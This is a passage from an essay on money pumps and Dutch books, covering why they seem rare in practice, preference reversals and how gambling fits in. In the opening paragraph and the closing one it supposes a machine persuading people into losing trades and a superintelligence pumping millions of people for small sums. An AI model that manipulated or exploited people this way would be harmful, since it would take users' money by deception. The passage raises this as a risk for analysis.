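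The machine could also use persuasion in a Dutch book, by talking Anna out of her doubts about the second bet. But a machine that could do this reliably could probably persuade her to buy something overpriced or to give it money, and the same methods would work on her neighbour. Losses due mainly to persuasion therefore give little support to premise 5, that the person's incoherence is to blame.

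### Why real money pumps seem rare

The lack of known money pumps doesn't show that people are fairly consistent. Laibson describes two versions of the argument that it does. In one, inconsistent people lose so much money that they stop mattering to the economy. In the other, such losses are rare, so inconsistent preferences must be rare too. Laibson and Yariv's theorem undermines the second version, because in a competitive market people with very strange preferences also avoid Dutch books. The preference reversal experiments also count against it, since they found plenty of inconsistency among people who had not been money-pumped.

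Another possibility is that money pumps are common but have other names. In the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, people disagreed about whether gambling is one. One contributor said gamblers are paying for a service they strongly desire. Another objected that you could explain away any money pump by saying the victim enjoys it. A third answered that if someone gets something out of the cycle, it isn't a true money pump, because in a pump the victim trades back everything they gain.

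The third reply seems right, and it suggests a way to tell the difference. We can ask whether people would still make the trades if they saw the whole series and its total cost in advance. Some casino customers would, because they expect to lose and want an evening out. The student in Lichtenstein's interview presumably would not have paid 149 points to finish with nothing. Many people who pay unexpected bank fees would also refuse if they saw the total, but they aren't victims of a money pump, because they didn't know the terms. The test is harder to apply to compulsive gamblers, who may know exactly what they are losing and wish they could stop.

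Loomes and colleagues think that openly pumping people for money is mostly confined to confidence tricks. They suggest that people avoid these tricks more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door or by email, than by having consistent preferences. This fits Beckstead's suggestion that people refuse to act on their preferences when doing so would lead to an obvious loss. Such rules protect even people who don't understand the trick, but they work less well when the offer comes from a familiar shop or an assistant they use every day.

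Pumping people individually may also be too much trouble. A human trader would have to learn a person's prices, find an inconsistency and arrange several trades, perhaps to make a few dollars before the person noticed. Someone with those skills can usually earn more by trading in a large market or selling a product with hidden fees. A superintelligence could do the same work for millions of people at very little cost, so this explanation is the least reassuring about the future. If it took $1.49 from each of ten million people in a single cycle, it would make $14.9 million, even if they all refused to trade again. It would have to reach them all before they warned each other, but many might not bother to warn anyone about such a small loss.
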